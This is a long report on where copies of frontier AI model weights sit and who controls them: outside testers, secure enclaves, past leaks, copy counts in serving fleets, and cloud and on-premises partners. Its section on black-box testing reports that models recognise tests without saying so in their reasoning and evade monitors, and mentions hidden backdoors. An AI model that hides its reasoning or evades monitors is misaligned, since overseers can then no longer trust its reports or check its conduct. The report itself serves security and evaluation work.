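A supervised reading room would give testers full access inside a secure building and make it hard to take anything out. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose the kind of facility intelligence agencies use for secret documents. Visitors hand over their phones, guards control the entrance, and shielding blocks sound and radio signals. A cheaper option is a locked-down laptop with only a screen and keyboard, connected to the company's research system.

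Such a room is useful because the weights are so large. Two terabytes written out as text come to about 4 trillion characters. At 10,000 characters per screen and one screen per second, displaying them all would take nearly 13 years. Displaying the data as a denser pattern of dots would be faster, so the room still has to be free of cameras. An encryption key would fit on a single screen, so nobody in the room should be able to display one.

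Volkov and colleagues think such rooms could be cost-effective in universities and AI hubs, but they leave the calculation to later work. They also leave open whether testers would lose 20% or 90% of their productivity there.

Sending testers the weights gives them the most freedom but leaves the developer with the least control. The tester then keeps a complete copy on systems with their own administrators, backups and passwords. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require testers to destroy data, security screening for testers' staff, and environments that block exports. After handing over the weights, the developer needs the tester's cooperation to check that data was destroyed and staff were screened, and it loses the technical means to block exports.

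### Which arrangement testers have used

The best-known testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research. All have tested models from leading companies, but it is harder to establish where the weights were during the tests, because "access" can mean any of the four arrangements.

AISI has the longest public record. According to eWeek, it receives pre-deployment access to recent frontier models, including Google DeepMind's. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after the announcement. Anthropic's June 2026 system card has sections on AISI's tests of capabilities, safeguards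 and alignment. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* covers tests of that model by AISI and Apollo but does not state what form of access they had.

AISI and CAISI have both worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on safeguards. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its part as a voluntary collaboration to find vulnerabilities. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a law firm's summary, mentions "deep system access" from the developers but doesn't say where the weights were. The phrase could equally mean a special API with classifiers switched off or the weight files themselves. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* says that the US has also used a classified benchmark alongside CAISI's evaluations since June 2026.

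METR reports that OpenAI gave it access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release, along with some background and technical information. METR may not have received the checkpoint file, since a developer can run an earlier version on its own servers and let testers query it. For GPT-5, by METR's account, OpenAI shared sensitive information and in return required that OpenAI's communications and legal teams review and approve METR's report. Charnock and colleagues write that OpenAI also confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which gave METR some assurance without further access.

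None of these descriptions shows that a copy left the developer's control. Charnock and colleagues say that outside testers are often limited to black-box access and have days rather than weeks to work. For example, Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It would be hard to transfer a frontier model to another organisation, secure it there and get it running in a few days. API access is therefore the most likely arrangement in most of these cases, though the evidence isn't conclusive in every case.

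Developers may still transfer weights to testers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, including studies of activations, but that this usually requires close ties to the developer, such as employment there. Trask and colleagues know of no outside tester who has received unprotected frontier weights so that test questions could stay secret. That statement does not cover transfers made for other reasons.

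Developers are reluctant to share weights with outside evaluators for the same reasons that make weights worth stealing. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that a company might restrict access to weights even among its own staff.

Keeping the weights also lets the developer decide whether a test takes place. Anthropic declined to give AISI early access to Mythos 5.1 before launching it on 1 September 2026, but gave similar US organisations early access, according to a *Financial Times* report described in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A tester with its own copy of a model could keep studying it without permission, but would still depend on the developer for the next model.

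Outside testing can affect how long a developer keeps copies, even when every test runs on its own servers. Charnock and colleagues want testers to have continued access to the same version after a newer one replaces it, so that others can repeat the work. The developer would then have to keep the old weights, at least in storage.

### How much can testers learn without a transfer?

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). According to summaries by Charnock and colleagues and by Hurel and colleagues, testers who see only inputs and outputs can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, their choice of inputs biases the result, and they may misread what causes a behaviour. These black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear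 only after a particular trigger. With access to the internals, testers can search for dangerous inputs systematically, look for signs of hidden abilities and fine-tune the model to bring those abilities out. Casper also co-wrote Charnock's paper, so it is not fully independent of his own.

The newest models strengthen the argument for giving outside testers more than an API, because their written reasoning has become less dependable as evidence. Anthropic reports in its system card that Mythos 5 often recognises that it is in a test and doesn't always say so in its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning, but an outside tester with only an API would still be relying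 on it.

However, this is an argument for access to the internals, which testers can get without holding the weights. Casper and colleagues themselves suggest on-site testing and APIs that keep the weights on the developer's servers. Volkov and colleagues are right that a text-only API rules out most interpretability work, but a remote interface could also offer activations, gradients and fine-tuning. The developer's staff would need time to build and supervise it.

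Another weakness of a remote interface is that the developer can see the tests. Questions that leak into training data make later scores meaningless, and a tester may not want to rely on the company's promise to keep no logs. One solution is a secure enclave, a protected part of a machine that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The developer sends in the weights and the tester the questions. The enclave then runs code that both have approved, releases the result and shuts down.

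OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, rehearsed this in 2024 with Anthropic and AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the rehearsal in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's weights, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions. A researcher wrote the test using fake versions of the model and the data. The two organisations then approved the code, and an enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

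In an August 2026 pilot, Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, and AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested it with unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on harmful content in the local context. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the testers could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that the model's answers were also hidden from Google.

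The pilot showed that two organisations could complete such a test with secrets they cared about, but it required more trust in Google than the design is meant to require. Both sides should be able to check that none of the code can send data out, but part of Google's code for running the model was proprietary and could not be fully inspected, which AVERI accepted. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders could not reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system, and that Google's own services signed and verified the evidence of what was running.

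Google streamed the uncompressed model into the enclave, so the enclave held a copy of the weights. But the machine was in Google's own cloud, and the copy stayed in Google's custody. The pilot is good evidence that a developer can offer private testing on its own premises, but weaker evidence that it could safely send its weights to an enclave on another organization's premises.

Scale is another problem. The test machine had one accelerator with 80 GB of memory. A trillion-parameter model at 16 bits would need at least 25 accelerators that size just to hold its weights (2,000 GB ÷ 80 GB), and the connections between them would also need protection. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* warns that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could reveal information about the model.

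Estimates differ on how much work remains. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which appeared before the Gemini pilot, says that enclave testing must become significantly more efficient before it is practical for frontier models. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5% and regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Their evidence comes from a single accelerator, so it doesn't settle the question for a model spread across dozens.

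### Two models that leaked from recipients

Model weights have leaked after a transfer in two known cases. In one, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model meant for approved outside researchers, in February 2023 and sent them the full weights. About a week after the announcement, according to Volkov and colleagues, the model leaked on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Anyone could then download it through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

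Volkov and colleagues note that some people speculated the leak was intentional, but Hurel and colleagues classify it as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors combined with inadequate protection. That describes Meta's part in the leak, but someone also had to upload the files. Meta controlled who received the first copies by approving recipients, but it had no control over what they did with the files afterward.

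The risk of a leak also rises with the number of recipients, even if each one is trustworthy. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 63% with a hundred (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The 1% figure is invented for illustration.

According to Volkov and colleagues, Mistral shared a 70-billion-parameter model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it in January 2024. Once the model was public on Hugging Face, asking for the files back would have achieved little, and Mistral's chief executive suggested that the page should credit the company.

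Both leaks were possible only because the recipients had the weights. People with only API access could have shared their passwords or collected the model's answers, but they would have had no file to post, and the developer could have cut off their access.

Neither case shows how often safety testers leak models. Mistral's partners were developing applications, and Meta was supplying its model to researchers in general. Safety testers might be more careful, and there are fewer of them. Hurel and colleagues note that companies still disclose few incidents involving frontier models, so the public cases give a minimum number of leaks, not a rate.

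## Why does serving more users require more copies?

One complete copy of a large model can answer thousands of people at once, but not millions. The chips that hold it can process a limited number of tokens per second, and every open conversation takes up some of their memory. When demand exceeds either limit, the developer has to load another copy of the weights onto a different group of chips.

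Serving also spreads copies more widely than training does. Jain and colleagues point out that during training the weights keep changing and stay on a few tightly managed clusters. After training, the weights stay the same across millions of requests, and developers copy them to several kinds of rented chips in many places.

### From the master file to an answer

A released model starts as a master file (in practice a set of files), which holds the final weights that the developer exported after training, usually at 16 bits. To reach users, the weights go through five steps:

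1. **Conversion.** Engineers turn the master into a version for a particular chip, often with fewer bits per weight and a different layout. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running that model with the open-source serving program vLLM, loads a separate 4-bit version made for Huawei's Ascend chips.
2. **Regional storage.** The developer copies the converted files to an object store in each region, meaning a group of neighbouring data centres. Otherwise every server that started up would have to fetch terabytes over a long-distance link.
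3. **Local disk.** A server downloads the files from the regional store and often keeps them on its own disk as a cache, so that it can restart without another download.
4. **Host memory.** The server reads the files into its ordinary memory.
5. **Accelerator memory.** The server sends each chip its shard of the weights.

A user's question arrives at a gateway, which routes requests to the appropriate servers, according to Guo and Tomlinson. The chips there produce the answer, and the server sends it back. This doesn't create a new copy of the weights, however long the conversation is.

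Local caches save a lot of time. For illustration, a server would take over eight minutes to download 1 TB of weights from a regional store at 2 GB per second, but under two minutes to read them from a local disk at 10 GB per second. An operator who starts and stops servers every day therefore has a good reason to leave the files on them.

How long each copy lasts depends on whether only the program stops or the whole machine loses power.

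| Where the weights are | After the serving program stops | After the machine loses power |
|---|---|---|
| Master and regional stores | Files remain | Files remain |
| Local disk cache | Files remain | Files usually remain, unless the disk is a temporary one that the cloud provider wipes |
| Host memory | Data may remain until other programs need the space | Data is lost |
| Accelerator memory | Space is free, but old data may remain until something overwrites it | Data is lost |

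Copies on disk can outnumber copies in memory. The DeepSeek V4 Pro guide describes a setup that spreads one copy across the memory of four machines with eight chips each. If every machine keeps a full set of files on its own disk, there are four copies on disk. There is only one if the machines read from a shared folder or if each saves only the shards it needs.

### The serving unit

Each serving unit, the group of chips that answers requests together, holds one complete copy of the weights. The minimum size of a unit depends mainly on how much memory its chips have. DeepSeek's R1 and V3.2 are useful for comparison because both have roughly 671 billion parameters and their weights are public.

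| Source | Model and precision | Chips in the unit | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindSpore's *Multi-machine Parallel Inference (DeepSeek R1)* | R1, 8-bit | 16 Huawei Ascend chips, 64 GB each | 1,024 GB |
| vLLM's *DeepSeek R1* | R1, 8-bit | 8 Nvidia H200s, 141 GB each | 1,128 GB |
| vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* | V3.2, 8-bit | 4 Nvidia GB300s, about 288 GB each | 1,152 GB |
| The same guide | V3.2, 4-bit | 2 Nvidia GB300s | 576 GB |

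Each of the three 8-bit units has a little over a terabyte of memory, but the weights need only about 671 GB. Most of the rest holds key-value (KV) caches, which store the model's intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. Each user needs a separate cache.

This limits how many people can share a copy. Reading the weights from memory takes about as long for one user as for fifty, so serving software processes many requests in a batch. A larger batch serves more requests per reading, but it needs more space for KV caches and each step takes longer. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) identifies memory capacity and latency targets (limits on how long users should wait) as the constraints on batch size. Once the batches are full, new users have to wait or the operator has to start another unit.

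The number of copies in memory follows from this:

**copies in a region = (peak demand ÷ throughput of one unit), rounded up, + spares**

The total is the sum over all regions. Suppose one unit can generate 100,000 tokens per second, and the operator keeps one spare unit in each region.

| Region | Peak demand (tokens per second) | Units needed | With one spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950,000 | 10 | 11 |
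| B | 120,000 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 10,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Total for separate regions | 1,080,000 | 13 | 16 |
| Everything in one region | 1,080,000 | 11 | 12 |

Splitting the service across regions adds four copies for the same number of users. The real difference could be larger, because regions in different time zones peak at different hours, and a single site could use the same units to serve them all.

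Serving more users doesn't require more copies in regional storage unless the developer opens new regions. Regional stores hold one copy for each combination of region, format and model version, or more if they keep full replicas. The number of copies in disk caches, however, grows with the number of servers.

### Faster answers need more copies

An operator can make answers faster by putting fewer requests on each chip, but then needs more units to meet the same demand. DeepSeek's published test curves show this for its V4.1 Flash model on Nvidia's B200 and Huawei's Ascend 950. Both tests used units of 64 chips and conversations of about 130,000 tokens. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, gives values that a contributor read off the charts. The table applies those values to a hypothetical demand of 10 million generated tokens per second.

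| Requests per chip | Ascend: tokens per second for each user | Ascend: units needed | B200: tokens per second for each user | B200: units needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 338 | 58 | 363 | 54 |
| 64 | 131 | 19 | 280 | 9 |
| 256 | 39 | 16 | 108 | 6 |

At 64 requests per chip, one copy serves 4,096 requests at once. Cutting the load to eight per chip makes answers on the Ascend about two and a half times as fast but requires three times as many copies. Raising it to 256 makes each answer less than a third as fast and saves only three units, because the chips are already close to their limit at 64.

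The article estimates that DeepSeek's live Ascend service runs about 64 requests per chip, based on DeepSeek's reported speed of about 138 tokens per second for each user. DeepSeek has not published the actual number of requests per chip.

The size of the unit also matters, at least for models made of experts, because each token uses only a few of them. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains how an operator can send each token only to the chips that have the experts it needs. With more chips in the unit, each chip has fewer expert weights to read. DeepSeek compared spreading the experts over 8 chips and over 64, and 钛媒体 reports that 64 chips did better throughout. So for generating text, the more efficient arrangement also uses fewer copies. Beyond some number of chips, the gain disappears because the chips spend more time communicating and waiting for each other.

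### Other reasons the count rises

Operators need spare units because hardware fails. One spare in each region covers a broken server, but covering the loss of a whole region takes many more. If a service runs in three equal regions and must survive the loss of any one, each region needs enough units for half the total demand instead of a third. That raises the number of copies by 50%. With six regions, the increase is 20%.

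Data-residency rules require companies to process some customers' data within a particular country or group of countries. A developer that accepts such customers has to put at least one unit there, and probably a spare, even if units elsewhere are idle. It may also have to use whichever cloud provider operates there.

Using several kinds of chip means storing the weights in more formats, and it makes spares harder to share because a unit normally runs on one kind of chip. elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, reports that Anthropic deploys its models on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and two kinds of Amazon chip, and that OpenAI arranged to add chips from AMD and Broadcom. A Beijing research institute went further and adapted DeepSeek-V4-Flash to more than eight chip architectures, according to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from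 Nvidia* (2026). But that was an open model, and a developer with secret weights has less reason to support so many.

New releases also add copies, because operators rarely shut down the old version on the same day. An operator who loads a complete new fleet before shutting down the old one briefly doubles the number of copies in memory. Replacing a tenth of the units at a time adds only about 10%. Some business customers will want to stay on the old version for months because they have tested their products with it. Even if they send only one request an hour, the operator must either keep a unit ready in every region that still offers the old version or make them wait while one loads.

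### What brings the count down

Faster chips and better software let each copy serve more people. Updates to vLLM raised the speed of DeepSeek-style models from about 1,500 to 2,200 tokens per second on each H200 chip. An operator therefore needs about a third fewer chips for the same work, and vLLM's developers list needing fewer copies as one of the benefits. Operators may instead use the extra capacity to serve more users.

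A smaller model usually runs faster, so each copy can answer more requests if it runs on the same number of chips. But a smaller model also fits on fewer chips, and an operator who halves the number of chips per copy may end up with as many copies as before. Sending easy questions to a small model is a more dependable way to reduce the number of copies of the large model, and the small model's weights are less worth stealing.

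Operators can also reduce demand at the peak. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic raised prices and imposed rate limits as demand surged. Limiting how much each customer can send per hour pushes some work into quieter periods, when units would otherwise be idle.

### DeepSeek's service in early 2025

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its two main models, V3 and R1, so it has no secret copies of them to protect. But it has disclosed more about its servers than closed developers have, enough to work out how many copies its service used. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reports that over 24 hours in late February 2025, the two models together occupied an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800 chips each, and 278 at the peak.

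The system had two kinds of unit, and every unit held a complete copy of the weights. One kind processed users' prompts and passed the results to the other, which generated the answers. A prompt unit had 4 servers (32 chips) and a generating unit had 18 (144 chips).

If all 226.75 servers had been in prompt units, there would have been about 57 copies. If all had been in generating units, there would have been about 13. The true average must lie between the two, and DeepSeek's other figures narrow it down:

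- **Reading prompts.** DeepSeek processed 608 billion input tokens in the day, or 7.04 million per second. At 73,700 per server, that takes about 95 servers, which is 24 units.
- **Generating answers.** It generated 168 billion tokens, or 1.94 million per second. At 14,800 per server, that takes about 131 servers, which is 7 units.

This comes to about 227 servers, in line with the reported average, and 31 complete copies. If the mix was the same at the peak, there were about 38 copies then. These totals include both V3 and R1, so each model had fewer copies.

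The calculation assumes the speeds are per server. The overview gives them per chip, but Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives them per server, and only per-server speeds produce the right number of servers. DeepSeek may have calculated the speeds from the same totals, so the match is not independent evidence, but the split between the two jobs still holds.

Generating answers took more than half the servers but less than a quarter of the copies, because its units were so large. It is therefore hard to estimate the number of copies from the number of servers without knowing the size of the units.

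The number of copies also changed between day and night. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's explanation that it ran the service on all its servers during busy daytime hours and moved some to research and training at night. Shutting down a unit removed a copy from memory, though the files could have stayed on the servers' disks.

### Experts that appear twice

DeepSeek's units also held more than one copy of some weights. Most layers of V3 and R1 have 256 routed experts, and some experts get far more work than others. A chip with a heavily used expert can delay the whole unit, so DeepSeek added 32 duplicates of such experts, for a total of 288 per layer. This put nine on each chip in the 32-chip prompt units and two on each chip in the 144-chip generating units. Every chip also had the shared expert, which processes all tokens.

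Each unit still counts as one copy under the rule used here. The duplicates cover an eighth of the experts and can't run the model by themselves. An attacker who can't reach one server may find some of its experts on another, which makes the unit slightly easier to steal from, but the attacker would still need nearly all of the servers.

Estimating copies by adding up memory can give too high a count because of the duplicate experts. The 18 servers in a generating unit hold well over one model's worth of weights, but they contain only one full set of experts plus the duplicates.

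### Smaller units in 2026

DeepSeek's newer software uses different unit sizes. The company released its serving program, DeepInfer, in October 2026 and a version that runs V4.1 Flash on Huawei's chips in December. That version was already handling substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Generating units now have 64 to 128 chips, as 박정환's *DeepInfer* (2026) reports from DeepSeek's deployment notes. Prompt units have only two to eight. 钛媒体 quotes DeepSeek as saying that it uses the smallest prompt unit with enough memory. Each expert already gets enough work from a long prompt, and a smaller unit spends less time on communication.

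| | Early 2025 (V3 and R1) | Late 2026 (V4.1 Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in a prompt unit | 32 | 2 to 8 |
| Chips in a generating unit | 144 | 64 to 128 |
| Copies on 1,000 chips that read prompts | about 31 | 125 to 500 |
| Copies on 1,000 chips that generate answers | about 7 | about 8 to 16 |

Better hardware can raise the number of copies as well as lower it. When a few chips have enough memory to hold the whole model, the operator may choose to fit many more copies into the same building.

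Reusing earlier work offsets much of this. When a user continues a long conversation, the service can load the stored KV cache instead of reading the whole text again. In early 2025, 56% of DeepSeek's input tokens were in storage. In a two-hour sample of the Ascend service in December 2026, the figure was 97.2%, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026). Each chip could read about 26,000 new tokens per second, or about 930,000 counting stored ones. Without the cache, DeepSeek would have needed roughly 36 times as many prompt units for the same traffic.

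The number of copies in DeepSeek's current service is not public. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, says that DeepSeek and Huawei built a system of 128 linked chips, and that the released code omits the software that balances work across replicas. DeepSeek says that one cluster handles 155 trillion tokens a day, or 1.8 billion per second, which allows a rough estimate. If nearly all of these tokens were input and the chips read them at the Ascend rate, about 1,900 fully loaded chips would be enough. They would form between 240 and 970 prompt units, each with a complete copy. This count excludes the units that generate output, and the cluster may use other chips.

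### A hypothetical service with a billion users

The largest AI services have reached about a billion users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026) reports more than 1 billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app. Neither company says how many copies of its models it runs, so the following estimate is for an invented service.

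In both the low and high cases, the assumptions are that the service has 1 billion weekly users, one model answers all their questions, and demand is the same in every region. For each token it generates, the model is also assumed to read two new input tokens, beyond those whose processing it can reuse from storage. DeepSeek's ratio in early 2025 was about 1.6. The other assumptions differ between the two cases.

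| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens per user per day | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Peak demand compared with the average | 2 times | 3 times |
| Regions | 5 | 20 |
| Generating unit | 64 chips | 8 chips |
| Tokens generated per chip per second | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Prompt unit | 32 chips | 8 chips |
| New input tokens read per chip per second | 25,000 | 4,000 |
| Spare units of each kind in each region | 10%, rounded up | 25%, rounded up |

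The low case uses speeds similar to those of V4.1 Flash on recent chips. The high case uses roughly the speed per chip that DeepSeek achieved in early 2025, assuming a much larger model could be about that slow on newer hardware.

In the low case, the model generates 1 trillion tokens a day for users, which averages 11.6 million per second and peaks at 23.1 million. At that peak, each of the five regions has to generate 4.63 million tokens per second and read 9.26 million. In the high case, the peak is 347 million tokens per second, so each of the 20 regions has to generate 17.4 million and read 34.7 million.

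| Result | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Generating units per region | 4.63 million ÷ 640,000 → 8, plus 1 spare | 17.4 million ÷ 16,000 → 1,086, plus 272 spares |
| Prompt units per region | 9.26 million ÷ 800,000 → 12, plus 2 spares | 34.7 million ÷ 32,000 → 1,086, plus 272 spares |
| Copies per region | 23 | 2,716 |
| **Copies in memory, all regions** | **115** | **54,320** |
| Chips in use or spare | 5,120 | 434,560 |

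The high result is more than 470 times the low one, but the high case has only 85 times as many chips. Unit size accounts for most of the remaining gap. If the operator in the high case used 64-chip units for both jobs, at the same speed per chip, it would need about 6,800 copies instead of 54,320. It is less clear how much safer that would be, since many of the copies would share a security domain either way.

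Even the high case may be too low for a service whose users rely on AI agents, because agents work through long tasks and reread their own earlier steps many times. A headline on the page of 第一财经's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives 1.54 million daily users and 92 trillion tokens a day for a product called DeepSeek Harness, or about 60 million tokens per user per day. Most of these may be stored input, but if only one in a thousand were newly generated, that would still be 60,000 per user per day, six times the high case's assumption. But a company that sends most questions to smaller models would need far fewer copies of its best model.

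To estimate the number of stored copies, suppose that in both cases the regional stores keep the current and previous versions, without full replicas. In the low case, all the chips are the same kind, and servers load the weights straight from the regional store without keeping them on disk, so there are 10 stored copies (5 regions × 1 format × 2 versions). In the high case, three kinds of chip need three formats, so the regional stores hold 120 copies (20 regions × 3 formats × 2 versions). If each eight-chip unit is one server with the current version on its disk, local caches hold another 54,320 copies, which would remain if the fleet were shut down.

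## Which partners hold copies, and who controls them?

Most developers don't own enough chips to serve hundreds of millions of people, so they rent capacity from cloud companies. They also let some of those companies run their models and sell access. Some customers want a model inside their own data centres. In each case another organisation has the weights on its premises, but partners differ in how much they can do with them.

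### Four questions about a partner's copy

How much control a developer keeps over a copy at a partner's site depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Who owns the building? The owner decides who comes in, and a person standing next to a server can remove its disks or attach equipment to it.
2. Who administers the machines? Administrators install the software and can often read what is on the disks and in memory.
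3. Who holds the decryption keys? Encrypted files are useless to a partner that can't get the key.
4. Who can revoke or delete the copy? A developer may want to withdraw a faulty model, or to leave the partner altogether.

Several organisations often share responsibility for a copy. In a colocated data centre, the developer owns and administers the servers, while a landlord provides the building, power and cooling. On a rented cloud server, the cloud company's staff administer the hardware and underlying software, and the developer's staff administer what runs on top.

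A developer can store an encrypted copy at a partner's site and release the key only when a server needs to load the weights. If the relationship breaks down, the developer can withhold the key, and the partner can no longer use the files on disk. But a serving unit that is already running holds decrypted weights in its accelerators, so it can keep running until someone shuts it down.

A contract that requires a partner to delete its copy gives the developer less control than being able to delete that copy directly. Mistral chose which companies received its model, and an employee of one of them still leaked it.

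### Rented machines that the developer runs

In the simplest arrangement, the developer rents servers and runs its own service on them. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes two large examples. Oracle has built data centres for OpenAI, including a campus in Abilene, Texas, that will contain 450,000 Nvidia GPUs at full capacity. Amazon has opened an $11 billion campus used only for Anthropic's training and inference. Other customers can't use the machines on a single-tenant campus, but the cloud company still controls the site.

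The developer then relies on the cloud company to keep the company's own staff away from the weights. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses this protection as a selling point. According to AWSInsider (2024), AWS's goals by April 2024 included making it impossible for the infrastructure operator to access customers' model weights and letting customers lock out their own staff too.

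Until September 2025, a customer who had locked out its own administrators had no way to verify that a particular server was really set up like that. AWS (2025) then introduced attestation for its rented servers, including those with AI chips. A developer can use it to protect weights as follows:

1. When the server starts, a security component called NitroTPM measures the software. The result is a short code that would be different if anyone had altered the software.
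2. NitroTPM signs the code.
3. The developer's systems check the signature and compare the code with that of the approved software.
4. If they match, the developer's systems release the key that decrypts the weights.

This gives the developer good evidence about the software on the server, but the developer still has to trust AWS, which designed the component that signs the evidence.

Protecting the accelerators is harder than protecting the server's main processor. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security firm Pattern Labs, discusses two approaches. One uses protection built into the accelerator, and the other connects the accelerator to a protected area in the main processor.

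### Model services that a cloud company runs

Cloud companies also sell access to models from several developers through a single service, such as Amazon's Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers the model to AWS, which then makes a "deep copy", or full duplicate, in a deployment account. The Bedrock team owns these accounts, one per developer in each region, and the developers have no access to them.

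AWS describes the copied material as "inference and training software". This must include the weights, since Bedrock couldn't answer requests without them. Each region may therefore store a copy, and the files from the original delivery may be another copy.

The number of regions where a model is available is a poor guide to the number of copies. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists 27 regions, but customers can ensure that a request stays within the region in only seven of them. A customer can call Claude through Cape Town, for example, and get an answer from servers on another continent. If Bedrock offers a model for in-region use in all seven, AWS needs at least seven copies of it in memory and could have many more.

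Anthropic's guide adds that Anthropic staff have no access to the machines. Mantle, the inference engine AWS built for Bedrock, largely determines what AWS staff can do. Mantle's lead engineer, Anthony Liguori, describes its design in AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. AWS left out all the usual tools for logging in to a server, so its staff manage the machines only through automated systems. Mantle accepts only signed software updates, and the parts that handle weights also produce attestation evidence.

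These measures should stop a single dishonest administrator. They are weaker against AWS as a company, or against a government that gives it orders, because AWS designs the hardware and approves the software. Liguori's firmest promise is about customers' prompts and answers. He describes attestation for the weights but doesn't say outright that nobody at AWS can reach them.

According to Anthropic, Bedrock serves the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, only through an endpoint (the address where customers send their requests) that is older than Mantle. AWS may protect those copies as well as the ones it serves through Mantle, but Liguori's article doesn't establish that.

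Fable 5 was unavailable on Bedrock for a time in 2026. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, announced that it would return with stronger safeguards against misuse. Herzog doesn't say whether AWS had deleted the weights or had only stopped answering requests. Customers couldn't use the model there either way, but any weights AWS kept could still have been stolen.

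Google has a similar service for Claude. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* describes one version that Google fully manages, in which Google processes customers' data, and another that Anthropic manages.

Anthropic operates both versions of the Claude service on Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* calls them "Hosted on Azure", which runs on Microsoft's cloud infrastructure, and "Hosted on Anthropic", which runs on Anthropic's. Seven of the 18 Claude models on Foundry are available on Azure, and none of the seven is a Fable or Mythos model. Anthropic doesn't say why, though security could be a reason. But AWS runs Fable and Mythos models on Bedrock, so Anthropic has no general rule against placing its strongest models with a partner.

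A label such as "Hosted on Anthropic" identifies the company that operates the service, which may not own the building. Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon's data centres. Product names can also mislead. Anthropic runs the Claude Platform on AWS and processes its data outside AWS's security boundary, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*. On Bedrock, AWS runs the service and processes the data within that boundary.

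### Models in another firm's products

A partner may also build a developer's model into its own products. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini. They said Apple's AI features would still run on Apple devices and in Private Cloud Compute, Apple's own server system.

Weights that Apple adapts from Gemini are derived copies. Where Apple runs them in its own data centres, it is their custodian because it controls the administrators and the building. Google's control would then depend mainly on the contract. According to the announcement, however, Apple would also use Google's cloud technology, so Google may operate some of the machines.

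### Copies on a customer's premises

Some customers won't send their data to any outside cloud. Google lets them run Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud they can install in their own data centres. The strictest form is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks.

An air gap protects the customer's data and makes it harder for outsiders to steal the weights over the internet. It also stops the developer from deleting the weights remotely. Confidential computing could still prevent the customer's administrators from reading the weights, but they have the hardware in their own building and can spend as long as they like attacking it. A developer that wants more certainty can send its own staff to manage the machines or to collect the disks when the contract ends.

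At least one complete copy of OpenAI's o3 has been on a government computer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer there. Researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it. Venado moved to a classified network that year, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that it was running o3 on the machine's own GPUs, which requires a complete copy of the model's weights.

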